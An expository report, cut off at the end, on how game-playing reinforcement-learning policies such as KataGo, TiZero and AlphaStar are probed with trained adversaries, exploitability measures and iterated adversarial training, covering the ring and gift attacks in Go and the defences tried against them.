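Some games are large enough to be difficult for learning agents but small enough for software to calculate exploitability exactly. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) wrote software that does this for five games, usually in under 90 seconds. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish.

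They used the software to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO. The other four used techniques from game theory to make policies less exploitable. One of these, PSRO, comes from the paper by Lanctot and colleagues that measured the laser-tag losses. It repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of earlier policies and adds it to them, so training against fixed opponents is part of how it learns.

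For every combination of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds each. This took 5,250 runs for tuning and 1,750 for the final comparison, each 10 million steps long. Their measure is half the combined exploitability of the two players, which equals the average winnings of a best response that plays each role half the time. A score of 1 means a best response wins every game.

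None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general-purpose ones, and most did much worse. In the four board games, the median PSRO setting in the tuning runs had an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher. A method can therefore train against best responses and still produce a policy that a new best response beats almost every time. Part of the reason may be the amount of compute PSRO needs, because it has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each policy it adds.

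The amount of randomness in training made a large difference to the general-purpose methods. These methods include a bonus for varied actions, and exploitability was lowest on average when the bonus had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software packages set this weight between 0 and 0.01 by default, so earlier researchers who found that PPO did badly in such games may have used too little randomness.

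Unlike in the poker results, matches between the algorithms' best policies ranked them in roughly the same order as exploitability did. Head-to-head play can therefore be a reasonable guide to which policies are more exploitable, but a tester has to measure exploitability separately to know whether it was in a given case.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. Four of the five games are alike, they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. PSRO might do better in a longer comparison. The exploitability figures are exact values for the trained policies, so they don't have the uncertainty of the poker results.

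### Searching for situations instead of opponents

Exploitability is a single number that doesn't identify the mistakes behind it. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which a policy errs. They applied it to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days on a large computer cluster and was then the strongest system for simulated eleven-a-side football.

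MADRID varies the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. To judge whether TiZero plays a situation badly, it needs a comparison, and it uses 51 reference policies: 48 copies of TiZero saved during training and three bots that come with the game. A reference policy and TiZero each play the same situation against TiZero, and the difference in their results is an estimate of regret:

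regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps (a full match has 3,000). Regret is positive if the reference policy did better than TiZero from the same position. Like the other measures, regret is a lower bound on TiZero's true shortfall, because an ideal team might do better than any of the 51.

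The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores one situation per cell for each reference policy. At each step it picks a stored situation, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret again. The new situation replaces the one stored in its cell if its regret is higher. Storing situations by cell prevents the search from returning many versions of the same mistake.

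On random starting positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the situations that the search found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Videos of the worst cases showed several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
- Its players sometimes shot into their own goal without any pressure from the other team.
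- They shot from narrow angles when they could have moved to a better position first, or kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance.
- Its defenders, who always sprint, failed to stop attackers who moved slowly with the ball.

Most of the reference policies were earlier copies of TiZero, so TiZero may make some of these mistakes because it lost a useful response later in training. The comparison alone can't establish this, because an earlier copy can also do better by luck.

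Luck probably also inflates the regret estimates. The game has random elements, and Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four runs of each situation. A search that always keeps the highest estimate will tend to keep some situations where the reference policy scored well by chance. Replaying the stored situations with new random numbers would give an unbiased estimate.

An opponent may not be able to bring about every bad response that MADRID finds, because MADRID can place players anywhere and a real match might never produce some of those line-ups. Witty and colleagues' edited game boards have the same problem, although the success of the reference policies shows that MADRID's positions were at least playable. Any rival can exploit the weakness against slow attackers, however, by choosing to run slowly. Testing TiZero against a scripted team that never sprints would show how much this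 weakness hurts its results over a full match.

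## What did trained adversaries find in superhuman Go programs?

Simulated robots fall over easily, so their defeats are weak evidence about how a very strong policy would cope with an adversary. The best Go programs are harder targets because they play far better than any person. They also learned by self-play, which might be expected to remove easily exploited weaknesses, since any mistake an opponent can exploit may cost a win. Wang and colleagues tested this by training opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

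### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections directly next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A player can also pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession. In Wang and colleagues' games, each player scored one point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty intersection in an area that only their stones bordered. White received 6.5 extra points for moving second.

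KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, has a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from those probabilities, or it can first search by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, using the network to evaluate each new position. The number of positions it examines before a move is called the number of visits.

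Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search played about as well as a top-100 European player. They estimate that it was stronger than any human above 128 visits per move, and more than 600 rating points ahead of the best human at 512. People still need help to beat it in normal play. In July 2026, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start in the deciding game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

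### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues also trained their opponent against a frozen victim, a method they call victim-play. The adversary's network started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the weights.

The adversary also searched before each move. At its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest score:

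score(c) = V(c) + α × π(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after *c*, π(c) is the probability the network gives to *c*, and N(c) is the number of visits after *c*. N is the total number of visits for all the moves at that point, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. For example, suppose α is 1 and the network gives moves A and B a probability of 50% each. The search has visited A 49 times, with an average result of 0.60, and B 15 times, with an average of 0.50. A scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 8/50 = 0.68 and B scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 8/16 = 0.75, so the search looks at B next.

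An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves by the same method, to its own advantage, so a trap that a good player would avoid looks worthless. Wang and colleagues, like Timbers and colleagues, instead drew the opponent's replies from the victim's move probabilities. If KataGo's network gives a 90% probability to the move that falls into a trap, about 90% of the simulated continuations fall into it, and the adversary learns to set the trap.

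This version of the search treats KataGo as if it did not search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits playing a victim with 4,096 could need about 2.5 million visits per move.

Wang and colleagues trained each new adversary on a curriculum of increasingly difficult victims so that it could win some games at the start. The adversary first played early saved copies of KataGo and moved to a later copy whenever it won more than half its games. For the stronger of their two attacks, they then kept increasing the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

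### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that those stones were doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games removed only stones inside provably safe areas, so a few leftover stones could stop KataGo from scoring a large area unless it captured them first. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary's corner was enough to win.

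In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before it lost by 86.

KataGo lost through real mistakes under the rules it was playing, although the same play would not have lost a game against a person under human rules. Some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained under the rules used in these games more often than under any other set. KataGo's network also receives the rules as an input.

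The 2022 version of the study, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported only this attack, with a win rate above 50% against KataGo using near-superhuman search. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with settings closer to those of real matches, the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits.

Opponents much simpler than the trained adversary exposed the same weakness in an older KataGo network. Without search, that network lost every game to a script that placed stones at random and passed if KataGo had just passed and the script was ahead on score. Wang and colleagues wrote their scripts after watching the trained adversary, but anyone could have tried a random player earlier. Against the newest network, the best script won 45% of its games as White when KataGo didn't search, and no script did well once KataGo searched with four visits.

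To stop the attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 46% of the games between them with 2,048 visits each. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, the player who moves first loses stones, so passing is best. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat only the patched version.

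### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, mostly because the later victims searched so much. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. It used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
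|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched program show that the adversary did not rely on the patch, and they give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. The half point in White's bonus rules out draws, so one colour always wins under perfect play, and two perfect players who swapped colours would each win half their games. If the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

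More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, which gives it a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the further drop from 82% could be luck.

### What KataGo gets wrong on the board

An expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small square group that looked certain to be captured, deep in an area KataGo was taking over. KataGo's stones surrounded this group and joined into a closed ring.

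The adversary then spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and lost the ring and the game. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

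The strategy is risky because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a long group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own would pass four to the west. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can go round again and include the same liberties twice, so a ring with six liberties might appear to have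 twelve. The network would then greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappears when a position is edited to break the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits and found that a few parts of the network's 26th layer reacted strongly to whether the ring was closed. This helps locate the problem but doesn't establish how the network counts. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, and he agreed in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that it is "definitely" not proven.

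Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. If training weights each situation by how often it arises, a counting method that fails on these rings would barely hurt KataGo's results in self-play. In this report's terms, KataGo's behaviour in these positions began as close to an untrained guess, and the adversary turned it into a triggerable blunder.

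Search can't easily correct the error because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network still rates the ring as safe unless the search looks far enough ahead to find the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five such positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it failed to find a winning move even with a billion visits.

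The adversary also seems to have learned to set traps that the victim must look further ahead to see. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in wins by an earlier version of the adversary against a victim with far less search.

### Amateurs, other programs and human experts

To check whether the adversaries beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at the game, played both of them. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Wang beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu,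 the level of a novice.

The adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the adversary was also poor at exploiting some other versions of KataGo. It often beat one very early and much weaker network at first, but won less often as the adversary specialised in stronger networks. According to the expert, the early network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, and some of them happen to save the group under attack.

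Wang and colleagues next tested the cyclic adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), though its search still modelled both opponents as KataGo. These rates are low and rest on few wins, but a novice-level player should practically never beat either program. One of the researchers said in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the wins came from the same ring strategy. Wu reports that both programs also misjudge ring positions when he sets them up directly. The adversary may therefore have won so rarely more because it had trouble steering unfamiliar programs into ring positions than because those programs judge them better.

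People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help:

| Opponent | Result for Pelrine |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and then the strongest on KGS | Won 14 of 15 games |
| The same program with a head start of 3, 5 or 9 stones | Won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |
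| KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Beat both |

In the one loss to JBXKata005, Pelrine captured the ring but was already too far behind to win. The nine-stone games are the most striking, because a top professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so it is very unlikely that the adversary was exploiting a quirk of one network or a memorised sequence of moves.

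### Why a high rating did not rule this out

Elo ratings, which are common in Go and chess, treat the game as purely transitive. If it were, a player who wins 97.3% of games against an opponent should have a rating that is higher by

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 points

The adversary would rank as by far the strongest player in the world if it were judged only by its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but its games against people place it among beginners. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of KataGo's strength also assume that ratings carry over from one set of opponents to another. In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

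Experts already knew that Go programs could make elementary mistakes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early. Wu had seen several programs misjudge rings in about 2020 or 2021. But the researchers say nobody knew an opponent could exploit this consistently. Years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not revealed it. The trained adversary showed that even a player who is bad at Go can produce the position in almost every game.

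The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, which is a realistic assumption for KataGo because anyone can download it. Pelrine's wins and the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that an attacker can use the strategy without such access once someone has found it, but not that anyone would have found it without that access.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected to calling these games human victories, because a computer had found the strategy using a substantial fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that Pelrine had to learn a general plan and adapt it to each game. KataGo blundered regardless of who deserves credit for the wins, although the compute needed to find the weakness suggests that such weaknesses can be hard to discover.

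It is less clear how far the result extends beyond programs like KataGo. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also use convolutional networks and learned by similar self-play, so the weakness they share with KataGo could come from the network design, from rings being rare in training, or from both. Wu wrote in early 2023 that he did not know whether a different kind of network would have the same problem.

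## Does training against more varied opponents remove the hidden behaviour?

Training against more varied opponents changes what later tests find. A policy that has trained against an attack usually stops losing to it, but may still be easy to beat in other ways. The most demanding tests come from Go, where researchers trained new adversaries against each defence instead of only replaying the old attack.

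### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding the missing situations to its training by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions that already had a ring on the board. He added more positions as Go players found other kinds of ring, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he reported that KataGo's predictions in many ring positions had shifted dramatically within two months and were still improving.

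The original cyclic adversary then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the defence would also stop an adversary that could adapt to it. They trained the old adversary further against recent KataGo networks, and its win rate against the December 2023 network rose from 0% to 92%. It won with a slight variant of the original strategy, building nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 27% at 65,536.

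Tseng and colleagues trained a second adversary, starting from a copy of the cyclic adversary saved before it had learned to build rings. The new adversary exploited a different kind of mistake, winning 91% of games at 512 visits with what they call the gift attack.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The adversary has arranged the position so that blocking the recapture saves one of its dead groups. The sacrifice wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. The network's input also marks the moves that superko forbids.

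The gift attack worked less well against deeper search. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so probably the weakness existed before the ring training and nobody had looked for it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring-building adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built bigger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it because the games had begun to take too much compute.

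The table shows their main results and an earlier result by Wang and colleagues against the May 2023 network. The compute shares cover all the training behind each player, including the training of its earlier versions.

| Victim | Adversary's strategy | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits per move) | Adversary's compute, as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
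| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a fresh adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
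| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The original adversary had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits against a KataGo network with no such training, so the defence made KataGo harder to beat. But the win rates aren't enough to tell whether KataGo improved steadily from one version to the next, because each adversary was trained on a different schedule. For example, the adversary with the bigger rings also did better than its predecessor against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games. Its final stage of training used only 293 days of processor time, compared with 1,098 for its predecessor.

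### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also designed a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again. They started with a June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary games supplied about 10% of the moves it learned from, a far larger share than in KataGo's official training.

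Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in the training data. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, although the adversaries play Go badly. With very little search, it still lost many games, even to the adversary it had trained against.

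The adversary from the last round won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. It started from the same early copy as the gift adversary, so it could not already build rings, but it learned to. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the new adversary led KataGo to connect its stones with bamboo joints, a shape that is normally strong and efficient. By move 102, KataGo's stones formed a large ring.

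The fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. That percentage understates the attack's compute relative to the defence's, because the victim's total includes KataGo's ordinary training before the nine rounds began. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days of processor time, and the adversary used 1,401 days, or about 21% of that.

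The fresh adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help it. The original adversary's success, by contrast, had carried over quickly to victims that searched more. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection, at least against the fresh adversary, when it had time to search.

The defence made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the final defended one. The simulated runner also lost some of its ordinary skill after training against its adversary.

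Compute limited the number of rounds. The attack side took 18 times as much compute as the defence side, and some of the later adversaries were still weak when their training ended. Nine adversaries are also a small sample of the ways to attack KataGo. Each was trained from the previous one, so their strategies were probably more alike than if they had been trained separately.

### Did the type of network cause the weakness?

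The network's design may also make rings hard to judge, whatever the training games contain. Wu suggested that KataGo counts some of a ring's liberties twice. This explanation depends on the network's convolutional layers, which work mostly locally, although Wu had also given the network a way to combine information from the whole board.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which each layer can combine information from any part of the board. It learned from self-play, without data from convolutional programs. With 32,768 visits per move, it reached roughly the level of the best human players by their estimate, and it won two of three games against professionals.

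The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its win rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, so distance across the board can't be the whole explanation.

This is good evidence that convolutional layers are not necessary for the weakness, but network design may still matter. The transformer had little more than 1% as much training as the May 2024 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer might do better. They also cite a study in which a hybrid of the two designs handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though not perfectly. They think the most likely cause is self-play training, which all these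 programs share. Their experiment can't confirm this because they did not train the same network by another method.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are no longer the strongest. KataGo's training site lists two large new networks from March and April 2026, and its ratings are based on about two million games. All of those games are between KataGo networks, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the new networks would perform against an adversary.

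KataGo has also begun to use transformers. Its May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training them. *Transformers are here*, a later notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, announced that KataGo had released a transformer design and that the service had switched to it. AI Sensei reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. That is encouraging, but the notice doesn't mention rings, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness as KataGo.

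In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to the added examples. He still expects the network to fail in some configurations where the ring is large enough and the other details are unusual enough.

### More varied opponents in other games

Self-play can offer much more variety than a single fixed opponent. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) trained two agents to play air hockey with simulated robot arms. One trained only against the baseline program supplied by the organisers of a robot competition. The other trained against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, and a new copy of the agent joined the pool every 1,000 episodes. The scores are average goals over 20 matches of 15 minutes.

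| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained on the baseline vs baseline | 14.5 – 0.1 |
| Self-play agent vs baseline | 6.1 – 0.2 |
| Agent trained on the baseline vs self-play agent | 0.7 – 14.3 |

The agent trained only against the baseline beat it by more than twice the self-play agent's margin, but lost heavily to the self-play agent. A tester who looked only at results against the baseline would have picked the wrong agent for a tournament. Orsula concludes that the first agent had overfitted to one style of play.

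That is very likely, but the 0.7 – 14.3 result mixes two effects because the opponent was both unfamiliar and better trained. A match against an unfamiliar but weak opponent would have helped to separate these effects. Orsula also reports only one agent of each kind, though luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Adding old copies of an agent to its training opponents doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared three sets of training opponents for a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. The agents trained against their current selves, against earlier saved copies, or against a hand-written strategy called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent, so an evenly matched player would win 25% of the time. These are the results for agents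 trained with PPO.

| Training opponents | Win rate vs random players | Win rate vs greedy players | Win rate vs Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that had trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than an agent that had never trained against it. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent kept producing the same few situations, so the agent explored too little to find good replies. In air hockey, by contrast, the agent that trained against one opponent became very good at beating it.

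Patwa's results are weaker evidence against training with earlier copies. Each win rate in the table comes from one training run, and the margin of error for the difference between two win rates near 40% is about 4 percentage points, so the 2.9-point gap against Smart could be chance. Current self-play and training with earlier copies ranked in the same order under a second learning method, with gaps of 3.7 to 6.1 points.

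Patwa's explanation is that games against old copies use up training time on mistakes the agent has already corrected. The agents trained for only 320,000 games, and Patwa thinks the extra variety might help over a longer run. None of the test opponents searched for weaknesses, so these results can't show which agent would be hardest to exploit.

### Leagues and exploiters

The best-known attempt to build variety into training is the league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in Nature in 2019. The game is non-transitive, so AlphaStar's developers kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents and trained three kinds of agent alongside one another:

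- Main agents trained against themselves and against past members of the league. They were the agents that the developers wanted to make strong.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. They did not need to play well against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

A main exploiter resembles an adversarial policy, except that its victims can learn to counter it. The developers added frozen copies of successful exploiters to the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. They also periodically reset the main exploiters to an early network that had learned by imitating human players, which encouraged the exploiters to find new attacks instead of refining the last one.

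Choosing opponents at random from a large league would waste many games on opponents the agent always beats. One of AlphaStar's rules, which *Alpha-Kitten* also uses, gives more weight to close matches. If the agent wins a share *x* of its games against an opponent, that opponent's weight is

w = x(1 − x)

An opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the agent faces it about a third as often. The *Alpha-Kitten* version also sets a minimum weight of 0.01 and does not use the weights for 30% of choices, so that old opponents never disappear.

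AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder. That shows it could handle many styles of play, but not how well it would do against an adversary trained to beat the frozen final agent.

*Alpha-Kitten* compares training opponents more directly. Two of its recipes for training card-game agents differ in a single setting. In the basic recipe, saved copies of the learning agent gradually take over the pool of opponents. The other recipe reserves at least 40% of opponent choices for fixed opponents, including a random player, a rule-based bot and agents trained by other methods. Fixed opponents still made up nearly 60% of its games by the end of training. This recipe did best against all four outside opponents.

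This change cut the two language models' win rate against the agents from 14.8% to 7.3%, but the agents' average place in the playoff fell from 14th to about 18th of 20. The paper's explanation is that training against varied opponents prepares an agent for unfamiliar play, whereas training against copies of itself prepares it for strong rivals that play in a similar way.

The evidence for better performance against unfamiliar opponents is weaker than it looks, because only the two language models were unfamiliar. The random player and the rule-based bot were in the training pool. Also, the three agents from the recipe with extra fixed opponents were copies saved from one training run, and the five from the basic recipe were copies saved from another. Training again from a different random start might change the ranking.

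An agent can also do well on both measures. The playoff champion, trained with a third recipe, won all 19 of its matches and beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The three agents trained against extra fixed opponents beat the language models in 92.5% to 92.8% of games, a difference well within the margin of error. The champion's recipe used more self-play than theirs, so reserving games for fixed opponents isn't the only way to do well against outsiders.

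### Too many situations, or a concept the network does not learn?

The defences in Go may have failed because there are too many situations to cover, even though training may work on the situations it includes. Or the network may fail to learn the general concept, however many examples it sees.

The quick shift in KataGo's predictions supports the idea that coverage matters, as does the fact that almost all of the individual attacks stopped working once KataGo had trained on them. Wu describes in the Go Magic interview how the number of situations multiplies. Groups in a capturing race can have different numbers of liberties, share some of them, and contain small or large eyes (enclosed empty spaces that help a group survive). Three or four groups can be involved at once. Even if a ring position had only 20 features with two possible values each, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

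But a player who understood ring attacks would not need a million examples to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs can defend against all the ring attacks they found practically every time. The victim only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Changing the shape inside the ring hardly affects the difficulty for a person, yet adversaries used each new shape to defeat a network that had learned to handle the previous ones.

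Wu gives an example of a rule that the network may be applying too broadly. In general, a group needs two real eyes to be safe, and an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, because they can live with two eyes that look false. People also get this wrong at first, but usually understand it once it is explained, whereas the network seems to need examples of many variations.

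The nine rounds of attack and defence are the best evidence that the network generalises poorly. Ring games were no longer rare in this training, yet the final network still lost to a new ring. However, the games came from only nine related adversaries, so they were not very varied. In Lan and colleagues' relay tests, practice with states from one stranger made falls more common, but practice with states from sixteen made them much rarer. Nobody has measured how the number of different opponents in training affects the result in Go. To do so, researchers could train KataGo on 10, 100 and 1,000 types of ring and test each version on types left out of its training.

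A policy that does well on that test might still lose to an adversary. Suppose KataGo learned to judge 99% of 1,000 types of ring correctly. Its average result would look excellent, but it would still misjudge ten types, and an adversary needs only one that it can bring about reliably. So Wu can be right that KataGo now judges most ring positions correctly, even though an adversary still beats it in 75% of games.

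The two explanations are therefore compatible, since the number of examples a network needs depends on how much it learns from each one. In Go, poor generalisation looks like the larger obstacle, because people learn to handle rings from a few examples while KataGo still fails after a great many. But the gift attack doesn't involve rings, so a network that handled rings perfectly would still have been vulnerable to it.

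Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks more efficiently, so that a defence can train on many more of them. They also propose methods such as PSRO, which train against best responses, although PSRO's policies were among the easiest to exploit in Rudolph and colleagues' games. Another proposal is to let the victim keep learning while adversaries search for a weakness. All the attacks on KataGo relied on a frozen victim that kept repeating the same mistake while the adversary learned to cause it.

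## Does the same happen with cooperative partners and language-model agents?

Competitive self-play rewards an opponent for exposing a policy's mistakes, whereas a partner that shares the policy's reward benefits from avoiding them. Cooperative agents can therefore keep weaknesses that an opponent would have exploited, and they need different tests. Language-model agents are also harder to test because testers rarely know which counterparts a model was trained with.

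### Why partners avoid each other's weaknesses

Suppose a shared task pays both players 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It fails only if the partner brings about an awkward situation, which happens with probability p, and the agent then mishandles it, which happens with probability m. The expected reward for both is

J = 1 − pm

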